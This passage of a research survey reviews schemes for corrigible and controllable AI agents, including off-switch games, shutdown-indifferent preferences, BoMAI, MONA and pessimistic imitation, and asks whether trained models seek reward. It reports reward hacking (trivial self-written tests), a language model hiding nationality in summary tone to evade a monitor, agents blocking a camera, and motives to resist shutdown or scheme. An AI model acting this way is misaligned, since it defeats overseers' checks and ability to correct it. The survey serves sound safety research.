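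Whether an agent learns to avoid interruption also depends on the type of interruption. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a test in which an agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step, for up to 100 steps. One cell on its route has a 50% chance of freezing it there until the end, and a button off the route disables the freeze. If the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour to the button takes 16, the direct route is worth an average of $0.5\times40-0.5\times100=-30$ points and the detour 34. Q-learning would learn to press the button, because the freeze is part of the environment and doesn't just override the agent's choice of action. Leike and colleagues add that, like Sarsa, policy-gradient methods are not safely interruptible without modification.

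### Deferring to someone who knows better

An indifferent agent has no reason to want a working off switch. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that does. It wants to maximise a human's utility but is unsure how much the human would value a proposed action. If the action's value is $U$, the robot can act at once and get $U$, switch itself off and get 0, or wait and let the human choose between the two. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human allows the action. The advantage of waiting is

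$$\Delta=\mathbb E[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb E[U],\,0\}.$$

A rational human allows the action only if $U$ is positive, so the first term becomes the average of $U$ with every negative value replaced by 0. This average is never less than $\mathbb E[U]$ or 0, and it is greater than both if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

Suppose the robot thinks a new cleaning fluid has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of ruining the floor, which would be worth −20. Using it at once is worth $8-4=4$. Waiting for a rational owner to decide is worth 8. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, waiting is worth $8(1-e)-4e=8-12e$, so waiting is better as long as $e$ is below a third.

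| Robot's probability of ruining the floor | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect owner | Waiting is better if the owner's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | never |

A robot that is certain gains nothing by asking its owner, and it would bypass an owner who ever made mistakes. Bypassing a person is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But the robot's confidence may be misplaced. If the true risk is 20%, the robot believes it is 1%, and the owner errs 5% of the time, the robot acts without asking and gets an average payoff of 4, when waiting would have given 7.4.

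If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula becomes

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C).$$

$\pi'(U)$ is how quickly the chance of permission rises with the action's value, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from the human's knowledge, and the second is what it would lose if the human overruled it for no reason. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to arbitrary beliefs and types of human error, and reduces the robot's choice to five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lets the human first signal their preferences, and proves that uncertainty is still necessary if the human's rationality is limited.

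Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, a robot less confident than its evidence justified produced less value, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

The game also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Soares and colleagues had already raised a related objection. An agent that maximises people's inner satisfaction could be unsure whether stimulants or opiates work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. It is certain about how to find the answer, so it doesn't treat an objection to its method as evidence.

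### Having no preference about when to stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that the basic problem doesn't depend on numerical utilities. Suppose an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. It will reliably make a press less likely if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will make a press more likely if it prefers what follows one.

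The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on what other options are available, that replacing part of a lottery with something equally good makes no difference to the agent, and that it prefers a higher chance of a better outcome. It also assumes that the agent plans by predicting its own later choices and doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has interfered with the button. Interfering then only shifts probability towards the future the agent prefers.

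Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the theorem covers an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A request to shut down is evidence that continuing would do harm, so an agent could prefer to continue in general but prefer to stop once someone asks. An agent that respected people's wishes would also object to interfering with the button after such a request, contrary to the last assumption. The first reply is the argument from the off-switch game, so it fails for an agent that is sure it knows better. The second requires training to produce an agent that cares enough about people's wishes. Thorstad argues that anyone who uses the theorem to predict catastrophe must argue that training won't produce such an agent.

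The theorem doesn't apply to an agent with no preference between futures where the button is pressed and futures where it isn't. Ordinary indifference is too fragile to achieve this, because an agent that is indifferent between stopping with 10 coins and continuing for 10 would prefer to continue for 10.1. Thornley therefore proposes making the agent's preferences incomplete, under a condition called POST ("preferences only between same-length trajectories"). For example, the agent prefers two coins to one in a short run and six to five in a long run, but has no preference between any short run and any long one. This lack of preference can't be indifference, because if one coin and two coins in a short run were both as good as five in a long run, they would be as good as each other. Together with some further conditions, POST implies that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring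 how likely each length is, so it won't give anything up to change when it stops.

Thorstad describes an experiment in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way in small grids, where pressing a button postpones shutdown. They scored the agents on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is highest when every run length is equally likely, and usefulness is the share of the coins available for a given run length that the agent collects. The agents came close to the maximum on both.

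Thorstad objects that such agents give up too much. If a short run offers one coin and a long run offers 100, an agent that picks each run half the time can score perfectly on usefulness and still average only 50.5 coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the expected number of coins. POST makes some loss unavoidable, since an agent that always chose the long run for the extra coins would have a reason to postpone its shutdown.

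*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines incomplete preferences with the off-switch game's uncertainty and adds a third requirement, non-Archimedean utilities. These let one consideration take absolute priority over another, so that no amount of task reward could make up for disobeying a shutdown instruction.

### Ranking deference above the task

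Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (January 2026; preprint 2025), gets a similar ranking with ordinary weights. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five utilities. In order of weight, these reward waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task.

An impossibility result motivates the design. No single reward function makes a return-maximising agent meet all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions across worlds where the agent can shut down for a reward of 0, rewrite its reward to more than twice the normal maximum, or enter catastrophic states that its reward function scores as positive.

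In one round of the off-switch game, Nayebi's agent always waits if the weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ are far enough apart. One of the requirements, for task utilities between $-B$ and $B$, is

$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5.$$

Waiting raises the first utility from −1 to 1, a gain of $2\alpha_1$. It reduces the truth, impact and task terms by at most $2\alpha_3+\alpha_4+2B\alpha_5$ in total. With weights of 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1 and $B=1$, the gain is 20 and the loss is at most 19, so the agent waits no matter how confident it is or how often the human errs. Nayebi contrasts this with a result by Garber and colleagues, in which giving the human more information can make an ordinary assistant less willing to wait.

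An agent that defers to a human can still cause harm, because the human may approve a harmful action. To guarantee that the human benefits on average, Nayebi also assumes that the human stops the agent whenever they expect its action to be worse than a shutdown, and that an immediate shutdown does no harm on average.

The design directly rewards waiting, and the rules of the game carry out the shutdown, so much of the difficulty is in measuring truthfulness and irreversible effects. Nayebi says the framework isn't ready for current language models and that the next step is to learn the five utilities from data. In a single round, the probability of a failure is at most proportional to the errors in learning and planning.

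The theorem for many rounds has a much more restrictive condition. As printed, it requires each of three safety margins to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}=\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5$. One of the margins is at most $\alpha_4$, the smallest of the four safety weights, while $B_{\max}$ is more than four times $\alpha_4$. The condition can therefore hold only if $8\gamma/(1-\gamma)<1$, so $\gamma$ must be below 1/9. The agent would then give its next reward less than a ninth of the weight of its current one, and the bound on the probability of failure would still grow more than ninefold with each extra round. The accompanying guarantee of benefit requires the lowest expected task utility to be at least $B$, which is the maximum, and it then allows no error.

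The theorem also assumes that every agent the original creates inherits its five utilities. If an attacker replaces those utilities, no algorithm can determine for every agent and environment whether the agent will ever misbehave, because the agent might run an arbitrary program and misbehave only if that program stops. Checking whether the agent misbehaves within a limited number of steps is feasible.

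### Before, during and after an interruption

The schemes give the agent different motives at each stage.

| Agent | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximiser | Disables the button if that costs less than the expected loss | Resists if it can | If restarted, avoids whatever led to the interruption |
| Safely interruptible learner | Eventually acts as if nobody will interrupt it | Has no choice, because the system overrides its actions | Returns to the task without a lasting bias |
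| Indifferent agent | Pursues its old goal and pays nothing to protect or disable the button | Accepts the change, because it receives compensation | Pursues the new goal, and needs new compensation before any further change |
| Uncertain assistant | Asks first if it expects the human to choose better than it would | Treats the stop as evidence that its plan was bad | Has less reason to ask again as it becomes more certain |
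| POST agent | Pays nothing to change when it stops | Gains nothing it values by running longer | Has finished its run |
| Nayebi's agent | Waits for approval and keeps the switch usable | Stops under the rules of the game | Stays off, while any agents it created follow the same utilities |

Orseau and Armstrong point out that some interruptions call for preparation. If a robot's owner switches it off at two every morning, it should finish mopping the stairs or put up a warning sign first. A learner that acts as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to do either. Even if an agent has a suitable motive, it may be unclear what it should do when someone presses the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent putting up a building. If it lets go of its heavy machinery at once, it could endanger people nearby, but if it has to take down everything it has started, parts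 of the agent may need to keep running for days.

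## Can a short horizon or caution keep an agent's behaviour predictable?

An agent constructing a building is hard to stop safely because its plan extends days beyond any single action. Long plans also give agents their main reasons to resist shutdown, gather resources and take over their reward channel. Designers could shorten the plan until these behaviours no longer benefit the agent, or make the agent wary of anything that hasn't happened before.

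### A sealed room and a short episode

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), which runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, the agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and gives a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode lasts a fixed number of steps, and the agent maximises only the total reward of the current episode. If the operator presses the button to leave the room, the agent gets 0 for every step left in the episode, and then the door opens. The next episode starts only when an operator begins it, and the door then locks again.

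Suppose an episode has ten steps and honest work earns 0.8 per step, or 8 in total. After four steps, the agent could persuade the operator to leave and arrange for every later episode to give the maximum reward of 10, but this would end the current episode with only 3.2. An agent that cared about the next 100 episodes would give up 4.8 now to gain 200 later. BoMAI has no reason to, because it cares only about the current episode. Making the same request at the last step wouldn't change its reward for that episode, so the design makes the agent indifferent to outside power but not averse to it.

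To explore, the agent calls a human mentor, who is not the operator, to choose its actions for a whole episode. The probability of calling the mentor is proportional to how much the agent expects to learn, up to a maximum of 1. The agent starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the expected sum of the squared probabilities is finite. It therefore calls the mentor less and less often, and in the limit it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

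The proof shows that this sum is at most the prior's entropy (a measure of initial uncertainty) times a constant the designer sets, divided by the prior probability of the true world and mentor. With an entropy of 20, a constant of 1 and a prior probability of one in a million, the bound is 20 million. That would allow two billion episodes in which the agent calls the mentor at least 10% of the time.

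### Why the agent must also believe in the box

Because of the room, the agent gains nothing from outside power, but it acts on what it believes. It might believe that its reward is the number the operator enters, or that its reward is the number the computer's memory ends up holding. Both hypotheses fit the data if nobody has ever tampered with the memory, just as the display and camera hypotheses did in the magic-box example. An agent that believed the second might trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later altered the memory.

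Cohen and colleagues address this with a prior in which each possible world is a program with two phases. Between episodes the program can use unlimited memory, but during an episode it can use only $\ell$ memory cells. Its prior weight is proportional to $\lambda^\ell$ for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. A program that treats the outside world as frozen during an episode only has to track the room. If a harmful program needs six more cells than that and $\lambda=0.1$, this factor makes its weight a million times smaller.

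The theorem calls a world model benign if its rewards don't depend on outside events that the current episode's actions cause. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. The proof combines three facts:

- The agent's most probable model eventually becomes accurate about what will happen under its own policy.
- With a strong enough penalty, that model probably ends up using no more memory than the true one.
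- Any model that is accurate enough but not benign needs more memory than the true one.

The last of these is an assumption. It would fail if a harmful model could save memory by describing the room slightly less accurately and use the freed memory to describe the outside world. As evidence, the paper reports that memory use rises with the size of the environment among better-than-median agents on a public leaderboard of reinforcement-learning tasks. This supports the general idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but it doesn't compare harmful and benign models of the same room. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, add that the agent's model need not represent the world in a way people would recognise, so designers may be unable to check it by inspection.

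The theorem also gives no limit on how long the agent takes to become safe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent should learn early that opening the door ends its rewards, especially if the mentor demonstrates this, and that it should learn this before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

Even a benign agent has a motive to convince the operator rather than to be right. The paper suggests asking it in a later episode for the best argument against its earlier proposal. The agent could also threaten to damage the outside world unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues consider this less dangerous than it sounds, because the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could respond to a threat by doing nothing after leaving.

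### One step at a time, with an overseer's forecast

BoMAI still plans across a whole episode. *MONA*, whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", reduces the horizon to a single step. A one-step agent would normally be useless for long tasks, so an overseer forecasts how useful each action will be later and adds this forecast to the reward. In state $s$, the agent chooses

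$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\big[r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)\big],$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval.

The main theorem uses the path criterion for instrumental control incentives. At each step, the agent can have an incentive to control the state its action leads to, the immediate reward and the approval. It has no incentive to control later states or rewards, because they don't affect the score for the present action. An ordinary reinforcement learner can have an incentive to control all of them. The agent may still try to mislead the overseer within the current step, but it gains nothing by preparing a deception for a later step.

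How well such an agent performs depends on the forecasts. If they equal the value of the best possible policy, the agent acts optimally. If they equal the value of continuing as some expert would, the agent does at least as well as the expert. In the cleaning room, suppose an expert vacuums half the time while the floor is dirty and otherwise waits. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expert's true return from the dirty room is 6.92. An overseer who correctly forecasts the expert's results scores vacuuming at 7.62, waiting at 6.23 and the rug at 0. The agent therefore always vacuums and gets a return of 8.18.

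### Three tests of MONA

Two of the paper's experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program, and the reward for the program depended on how many of those tests it passed. Another model rated whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem. The experiment used 649 training problems and ten training runs for each method.

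After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model tended to write the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, every test used a list that was already in order, and the program returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because otherwise it was too good at these problems for training to improve it.

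In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected the applicant using only its summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the constructed data, nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best average reward without using nationality was $0.7-0.3=0.4$.

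The model from ordinary training exceeded this score while almost never triggering the monitor. It learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and its score fell sharply when the researchers switched the nationalities in the applications. The MONA model scored roughly 0.4, and the switch did not affect its score. The penalty for mentioning nationality was not necessary to produce the hidden signal, because in one run the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions and the model from ordinary training still hid the information in its tone.

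The third test was a small grid where an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Agents with a long horizon blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole. When approval was accurate, the one-step agent pushed in one box, as intended. When approval was very noisy, agents needed a longer horizon to finish the task, but at some horizons they still performed well without blocking the camera.

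The researchers built a trick that earned extra reward into all three environments, so the experiments show that MONA can prevent such tricks but don't measure how often they arise. In another environment, the researchers expected ordinary training to make two bidders collude in auctions. The bidders explored collusion but didn't settle on it, so MONA had no lasting collusion to prevent.

### What MONA leaves open

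The approval has to be a forecast of results, not a measurement of them. When the researchers scored each loan summary by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision, the agent learned to influence that copy through the summary's tone. The same problem can arise if an overseer relies on a forecaster, such as a prediction market. Traders who notice the signal hidden in a summary may correctly predict a high score, and the overseer will then approve of the summary without knowing why.

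MONA doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step, such as writing a program that recognises the expected tests and returns memorised answers, so designers have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge. A model may also pursue a long-term trick for reasons unrelated to MONA training, or happen to take the trick's first step because that step also looks good in the short term. The paper doesn't prove that shorter horizons always reduce reward hacking. Even reward doesn't always rise with the horizon. In one small example, a one-step agent earns 91 and a two-step agent earns −91.

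MONA's loss of performance is clearest where the reward is reliable. In its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a 37th move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved of it, so a MONA agent would have been unlikely to learn it. The MONA paper recommends closer monitoring for the systems of early 2025 and presents MONA as preparation for more capable ones.

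### Acting on the worst plausible model

A cautious agent can plan far ahead and still avoid surprises. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that ranks possible worlds by the probability it assigns them and keeps the most likely ones until their total probability exceeds $\beta$. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected return across those worlds.

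Suppose a robot assigns an 80% probability to a new cleaning fluid being harmless and a 20% probability to it ruining the floor.

| Plan | Value if the fluid is harmless | Value if it ruins the floor | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the fluid | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Vacuum | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An ordinary maximiser uses the fluid. With $\beta=0.95$, the pessimistic robot considers both worlds, so it vacuums. With $\beta=0.7$, it considers only the first world, so it uses the fluid.

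Pessimism discourages exploration, so this agent also has a mentor. At each step, the agent samples a world and a model of the mentor from its beliefs. It defers to the mentor if following that model in that world would be worth more than its pessimistic value plus a random positive amount, or if its pessimistic value is 0. If the robot thinks the mentor is equally likely to use the fluid or vacuum, and the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, it defers with probability $0.5\times0.8\times0.2=8\%$. The mentor then decides whether to try the fluid, and the robot learns from the result.

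### A guarantee against unprecedented events

The safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that hasn't yet happened and that a program can recognise within certain limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, except when the mentor chooses the action, is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world. The proof uses a "doom" world that matches the true one until $E$ happens and gives a reward of 0 from then on, and $c_E$ is that world's prior probability divided by $w(\mu)$. Because the two worlds match until $E$ happens, no observation before then can change this ratio. If $\beta$ is high enough, the doom world stays on the agent's list, and any action that causes $E$ has a pessimistic value of 0. The agent then does something else or defers.

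Dogmatic priors use the same kind of threat, but they require someone to specify the forbidden behaviour. In this design, the prior already contains a doom world for every suitable event, including disasters nobody has thought of. The same proof covers every event whose $c_E$ is at least a given value.

A 99% guarantee can require extreme pessimism. If $c_E$ and $w(\mu)$ are both 1/1,000, $\beta$ must be 0.99999999, though 0.999995 is enough if the mentor's early actions have already raised the agent's belief in the true world to one half.

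The agent doesn't distinguish harmful new events from beneficial ones, so it would leave both the first explosion and the first cure for a disease to its mentor. If something new is about to happen whatever the agent does, all its actions have a pessimistic value of 0 and it has to defer. Once the mentor has caused an event, the guarantee no longer covers that event.

In the limit, the agent still earns at least as much as its mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to 0. It can also outperform a mentor who chooses between rewards of 1 and 1/2 by coin toss, because it eventually takes the higher reward more than half the time. These results assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true world and the mentor's policy. Cohen and Hutter give no finite bound on how long this takes, and the calculations are practical only for very simple sets of worlds.

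They also suggest that pessimism may prevent tampering with rewards. A pessimistic agent that still considers both the display and the camera hypotheses would assign covering the camera no more value than it has under the display hypothesis. They call this argument informal and ask for more rigour before anyone relies on it.

### Why staying close to an imitation can fail

Developers already use a form of caution when they train language models by reinforcement learning. They penalise the model for departing from a base policy, which is usually the same model before this training, when it only predicted human text. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

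$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,b)=\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{b(a)},$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy and $b$ the base policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Making an action certain when the base policy gives it a probability of 1% costs $\ln100\approx4.6$ nats, and if the base policy never takes an action, no finite budget allows it.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that the base policy is only an imitation of the people designers trust. Suppose a careful cleaner never uses the rug, but an imitator that isn't sure of this assigns a 1% probability to using it. The cleaner's divergence from the imitator is only 0.01. A robot that uses the rug 1% of the time has a divergence of 0 from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the cleaner.

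The main theorem shows how a capable agent could exploit this uncertainty. It assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable model of the demonstrator and gives more weight to shorter programs. Any such model can be changed to behave as before until some new event happens, then switch to a policy with near-maximal reward. If the change adds $\Delta$ bits to the program, the changed model has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's weight, and no past data count against it because the event has never occurred.

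After the event, the imitator therefore gives the high-reward policy a probability of at least about $2^{-\Delta}$, so an agent that follows this policy diverges from the imitator by at most about $0.69\Delta$ nats in total. With $\Delta=1{,}000$, this is 693 nats, or less than 0.001 nats per action over a million actions. $\Delta$ is small if the event and the reward are easy to describe. "Add up the rewards" is a very short description, so the agent only has to wait for a new event that is also easy to describe.

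More training data barely helps, because as the data grows, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred increases more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, which adds up differences in probability, would be worse. Under a limit on that distance, only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even if the imitation is perfect.

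### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an openly available language model. Mixtral played a student, and a trained agent played the teacher. The agent's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, on a scale from 0 to 1. The unmodified Mixtral was also the base policy, and the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens (word fragments).

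With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and the agent's silence left room for many replies. The agent used most of its budget early to establish the pattern, after which staying silent used little more. With 10 nats, it followed the same strategy less consistently. In longer conversations with the same budgets, the agent was silent about as often as before with 10 nats and more often with 20.

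A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base policy does only once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that teachers in Mixtral's training data stay silent even that often, which suggests that the imitator overestimated the probability of a simple behaviour. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the base model's teacher to be better than the 10-nat agent in 85% of comparisons and the 20-nat agent in 89%.

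The experiment supports the claim that an agent can redirect an imitator towards simple behaviour for only a small penalty. It doesn't test the theorem's requirement that near-optimal policies are generally simple. Mixtral is also not an ideal Bayesian predictor. The results come from six agents, because the researchers discarded a seventh that had learned too little.

### An imitator that asks for help

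The proposed repair makes the imitator pessimistic. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Equal mixture | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
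| Vacuum | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Wait | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Use the rug | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.3 |

If model 1 is correct, the mixture still allows the rug at a KL divergence of 3 nats, while the pessimistic imitator rules it out. In general, as long as the true demonstrator is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is therefore within the same divergence of the demonstrator. By keeping more models, designers can make it as likely as they want that the demonstrator always stays in the set.

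*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) introduced this imitator. The cubed probabilities that it asks for help at each step have a finite sum over unlimited time, so requests become rare. Under the paper's assumptions, its total divergence from the demonstrator over $t$ steps grows no faster than $t^{2/3}$, so the average divergence per step falls towards zero.

When Cohen and colleagues proposed using the imitator, nobody knew how to approximate it efficiently. Several ordinary models could replace the set of plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues hesitated to recommend this where a catastrophe could happen, because the ordinary models might all miss the same possibility.

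### What each scheme gives up

| Scheme | Guarantee | Cost in usefulness | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoMAI | Probably ends up with no motive to affect the outside world | Can only exchange text with an operator, who must judge the work before leaving the room | Behaviour before the limit, and misleading the operator |
| MONA | No motive to control anything beyond the current step | Misses good plans that the overseer can't foresee | Single-step tricks, and motives from other sources |
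| Pessimistic agent | Probably never the first to cause a simple event | Leaves helpful innovations to the mentor as well | Events that have already happened, and very complex ones |
| KL limit with a pessimistic imitator | Probably stays within a fixed divergence of the demonstrator | Rules out strategies unlike the demonstrator's, and sometimes stops to ask | Harm that the demonstrator might do |

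MONA is the only one of these schemes that researchers have run on a language model, and it has the weakest guarantee. It also needs an overseer's judgement for every kind of step it trains on, whereas the other three need less human help over time. BoMAI and the pessimistic agent are guaranteed to match their mentors eventually, so their restrictions make them worse than an unrestricted agent, not worse than a person. Cohen and his co-authors expect BoMAI to do vastly better than people and a pessimistic agent to do modestly better than a human mentor, because an ideal reasoner could find patterns in ordinary observations that people miss. The pessimistic agent's advantage shrinks as $\beta$ rises, because it can rely on a pattern only after ruling out nearly every alternative.

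## Do trained models behave as the theorems predict?

The agents in most of the theorems maximise reward by definition, but a trained network doesn't necessarily do so. Training adjusts the network's weights after each reward, and the resulting policy may pursue reward, the task, or something else that was correlated with both during training.

### What reward does to a policy

In his 2022 essay, Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that would reliably rather get reward without completing a task than complete the task without getting reward. He argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce such agents, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot wasn't thinking about reward when it earned some, the update couldn't strengthen such thoughts. Training also favours everything that reliably accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching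 the one red object around, training favours seeking red objects as strongly as seeking reward.

Standard convergence theorems seem to contradict this because they guarantee that certain algorithms eventually find an optimal policy, and an optimal policy tampers if tampering yields more reward than honest work. But the theorems require the agent to keep trying every action, and Turner replies that a capable agent won't do so.

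A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a robot chooses once per episode between cleaning, which earns 0.8, and tampering, which earns 1. Let $p$ be the probability that it tampers and $z=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ the log-odds. A policy-gradient algorithm changes $z$ in proportion to the slope of the expected reward $J$:

$$\frac{dJ}{dz}=p(1-p)(1-0.8).$$

If the robot almost never tampers, the slope is almost zero. The table assumes a learning rate of 0.1 and average updates.

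| Initial probability of tampering | Updates until the robot tampers half the time |
|---|---|
| 10% | 660 |
| 1% | 5,400 |
| One in a million | 50 million |

The optimal policy is the same in all three cases, but only the first two robots are likely to get near it.

Turner also argues that an intelligent agent may deliberately avoid the reward channel. A robot that values putting trash away can foresee that pressing its own reward button would train it to press buttons instead, so it leaves the button alone. A realistic agent preserves its utility function for the same reason. Turner rejects the inference from "training selects for high reward" to "the agent wants reward". Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their main aim.

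He limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities without planning through a model of the world. He accepts that AIXI would seize its reward, but doubts that AIXI is the limit of any real training process. He also expects trained agents to place some weaker value on reward.

### What reward hacking by language models shows

Part of Turner's original case was that a network would know nothing about reward at the start of reinforcement learning, so other values would form first. In December 2025, he withdrew this claim for language models, which have read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. In the calculation above, their initial probability of reasoning about the grader may be high enough for training to amplify it. Turner now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that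 reinforcement learning won't produce them spontaneously.

He denies that the many reports of reward hacking refute him. In most of them, a model finds an unintended solution, such as writing the expected test answers into its program. Such a model may be aiming to pass the tests, or to appear to have done the task, rather than to increase the reward signal itself. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" could have any of several motives.

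The distinction between pursuing reward for its own sake and pursuing a task goal matters for the theory, but it may matter less to designers. A model whose goal is to pass the tests has an incentive to edit the test file, and one whose goal is to write fast code has an incentive to overwrite the timer. Everitt and colleagues count both acts as tampering because they interfere with the inputs to the reward function. A model with only a task goal could therefore reproduce much of the behaviour in the theorems.

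### Several motives can earn the same reward

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* approaches the question through the behavioural selection model, a framework from December 2025. In this framework, a motive gains influence over a network if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. Three families of motives can all do as well as possible:

- Fitness-seekers want reward, or something closely tied to being selected, such as being deployed.
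- Schemers want something that being deployed would help them get, such as long-term power, and earn reward as a means to it.
- Kludges are collections of narrower drives, such as passing tests in one setting and pleasing the reader in another, that together earn a high reward.

When the reward is flawed, a model with exactly the motive its designers intended scores slightly worse than these, because it passes up rewards it could get only by misbehaving. But training doesn't always find the motive that scores best, because the outcome also depends on what the network had already learned and which behaviours it happened to try.

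Redwood Research considers reward-seeking plausible because it is one simple goal that works in every task. Scheming also works in every task, but it requires the extra reasoning that reward is worth having only while it serves the long-term goal. That condition never comes into play during training, so the model may lose it. This argument differs from Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, which also starts from the goals that fit an agent's training but assumes that training picks one of them at random. If simplicity and prior knowledge influence the choice, we can't learn much about which goal a model will have by counting the compatible ones.

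Fitness-seekers also differ in whether they want reward for the whole episode or only the return from their current action. The two kinds behave identically if the only reward comes at the end of the episode. Redwood Research suggests that training with MONA's approval scores could produce the second kind, which might be less dangerous because a single action is rarely enough to seize control. The danger from the first kind depends on how long the model believes its episode lasts. The arguments that a reward-maximiser would seize lasting control assume a long horizon, which a trained reward-seeker may not have.

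### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A reward-seeker and a well-behaved model act alike if the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguishes them by changing what the model believes the grader rewards. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on those beliefs.

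The researchers generate thousands of articles, memos and other documents about a fictional world. In one version, the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. In the other version, the preferences are swapped. The researchers train one copy of the model on each version and give both copies the same programming tasks. If $f$ is the use of list comprehensions, $G$ the grader and $D$ the rival authority, the measure is

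$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f),$$

where $R$ is how often a copy uses list comprehensions. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents need two opposed authorities because an earlier version with only one gave misleading results: a model that learned that one authority liked list comprehensions tended to infer that the others did too. The documents also describe only what each authority prefers, never what AI models do, so the copies can't be imitating an example. Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been easier, but models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test and choose whatever they think the evaluators want.

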